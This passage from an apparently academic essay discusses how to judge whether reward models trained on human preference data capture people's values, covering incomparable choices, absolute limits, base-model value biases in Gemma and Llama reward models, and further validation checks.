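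Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives two more reasons why preference data will probably stay important. It is plentiful, and the alternatives tend to depend on experts, which makes them less democratic. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends the method more directly, arguing that developers can improve a system through local comparisons and by reducing harm, without first working out what an ideal system would be. In a 2026 article, Pattison adds that what critics see as defects, such as the lack of fixed principles and the constant revision, are strengths when people disagree and the problem is complicated.

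If Pattison is right, accuracy supports the modest but worthwhile claim that the model can identify which of two answers people currently judge to be better. But comparisons can't reveal an error that nearly all the annotators share.

How much it matters that a reward model matches annotators' labels also depends on why their judgements should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes treating those judgements as evidence from treating them as authority. If annotators provide evidence about which answer is better, they can be wrong, and a model that matches a wrong label is wrong too. If they have authority, their choice is itself a reason to act on it, much as a vote is, so accuracy is closer to the goal. The paper argues that nobody gets this authority just by being an annotator, so a developer who relies on it needs to explain where it comes from.

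### Values that people won't trade off

A weighted sum assumes that any two options can be compared. Wang's main argument is that some pairs can't be. The classic example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He thought neither option was better, but they weren't equal either. If they had been equal, a slight improvement to one would have settled the choice, but presumably he would still have been torn.

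No weighted sum with fixed weights can represent a choice that stays hard after one option improves slightly. Suppose option A scores 4 and 1 on two objectives and option B scores 1 and 4. With equal weights, both total 2.5. Raising A's first score to 4.2 brings its total to 2.6, so the model ranks A above B even if the person still finds the choice hard.

Wang suggests using several sets of weights that a reasonable person could hold, and treating a choice as hard when they favor different options. If the weight on the first objective can range from 0.4 to 0.6, B wins 2.8 to 2.2 at 0.4, and A wins 2.8 to 2.2 at 0.6. The small improvement raises A's total at 0.4 only to 2.28, so the choice stays hard. The scores are the same as before, so a multi-objective reward model could represent hard choices if its developers didn't collapse its scores into one number too early. Keeping the scores separate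 isn't enough, though, because preventing an atrocity and having a piece of cake are each better than the other on some objective, and nobody finds that choice hard.

Ordinary accuracy can't show whether a model recognizes when a person finds two options incomparable, because most datasets force annotators to pick a winner. Someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it or picked it arbitrarily. Drago and colleagues' "incomparable" label would help, but Wang doubts that most people can reliably distinguish incomparable options from equal or uncertain ones. A tester could instead find pairs on which a person has no preference, slightly improve one option, and ask again. If the person still had no preference, that would suggest the original options weren't simply equal.

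Perfect accuracy on a test also can't show whether a value is absolute or just very important. Suppose someone would never accept more harm for any gain in helpfulness. If the harmlessness gaps in the test are always at least 0.1 and the helpfulness gaps never exceed 5, a harmlessness weight 60 times the helpfulness weight will reproduce this person's choices perfectly. But if a more harmful response led by 10 on helpfulness and trailed by only 0.1 on harmlessness, the same weights would favor it by 10 to 6, and the person would still reject it. A limit on harm, like the one Dai and colleagues used in training, is a more natural way to represent an absolute value.

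Buyl and colleagues call a principle absolute if an annotator sides with it in every conflict. No principle met this standard in the human labels in HH-RLHF. The standard is very strict for crowdworkers' labels, since a single careless choice fails it.

### The same labels, different values

Even good labels don't fully determine what a reward model learns. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They had each reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions were about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists had classified under agency, such as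 "success", or communion, such as "friends".

For the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama models' included 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data gave their top scores to variations of "Love" (Gemma) and "Freedom" (Llama).

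To find the source of the difference, the team compared the language models underneath. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, the token's score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The score is high for tokens that Llama is more likely than Gemma to produce, and the first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would use. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models compared.

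The team then trained its own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical settings and the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Training on about 100,000 or more pairs from another dataset mostly closed it. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A pair of models from another team had a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's training method preserves more of the original language model.

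Christian and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with people's own answers, so the results don't show which family's rankings are closer to people's. But where the rankings differ, they can't both be right about the same people. One-word answers to abstract questions are also very different from ordinary use, and a model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" may rank full answers sensibly. In the earlier work, answers of up to nine tokens showed similar patterns.

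Still, the finding casts doubt on whether a result carries over to new situations. When the training pairs don't settle a question, the reward model's answer seems to come partly from its base model, and a test on similar pairs won't settle the question either.

### Checks that add support

It is useful to check whether the learned weights predict facts about people that the model wasn't given, as the weight on time did for business travellers in the Swiss train study. But that prediction doesn't establish that business travellers value time more than other people do, because their employers may be paying for the tickets.

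Accuracy on pairs where principles conflict can also tell us about human values, but principle rankings are more informative because they show which trade-offs the model gets wrong. Two models could both resolve 70% of conflicts as people do, with one making scattered errors and the other always putting obedience above avoiding cruelty.

A tester can also fit the weights in one situation and use them to predict choices in another. If the weights stay stable, that would support the claim that they represent a lasting value. Weights that change are harder to interpret, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to trade their values off differently in different contexts. For example, a joke may suit Reddit but not a medical question. The test is therefore more convincing if the tester says beforehand which weights should stay the same.

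The most direct evidence about reflection is whether people endorse what the model has learned about them. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they preferred an answer, and Movva and colleagues had an AI judge compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method found. At least one of the answer pair's four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. So the features often match the reasons people give, although people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons.

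People may not endorse the weights that predict their choices. Someone might admit that a bulleted list swayed them and still not want lists to count. A tester could show people their weights in plain language, let them make changes, and check whether the edited weights better predict the choices they make after careful thought. In a related approach from Movva and colleagues, developers can choose which preferences a model should adapt to. They estimated that 18% of Community Alignment annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. Learning a personal weight for this one feature from 16 conversations improved prediction by about one point of AUC, without adapting to anyone's politics.

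### What a low score rules out

Low accuracy can be more informative than high accuracy if the labels are reliable. Suppose a model's helpfulness score matches 60% of an annotator's labels, with a margin of error of 3 points. If the annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time when asked again, a good model could match at least 95% of the labels, so this score clearly fails to track what the annotator means by helpfulness on pairs like these. If the annotator repeats only 60% of their answers, the highest achievable accuracy is between 60% and 72%, and the model may already be about as good as possible.

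Low scalarised accuracy is hard to diagnose because the fault could lie in the scores, the weights or the choice of objectives. Trying every set of weights shows whether the weights alone are the problem. Pairs where one option scores higher on every objective are more useful, because no weighted sum with positive weights can rank the other option first. If accurate scores show that a route is quicker, cheaper and more comfortable, but travellers keep choosing a different one, the model has left out something that matters to them, such as the view.

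None of this refutes a claim about what people value on reflection, unless their choices are supposed to express those values. For example, a model that correctly represented how much smokers want to quit would predict their purchases badly.
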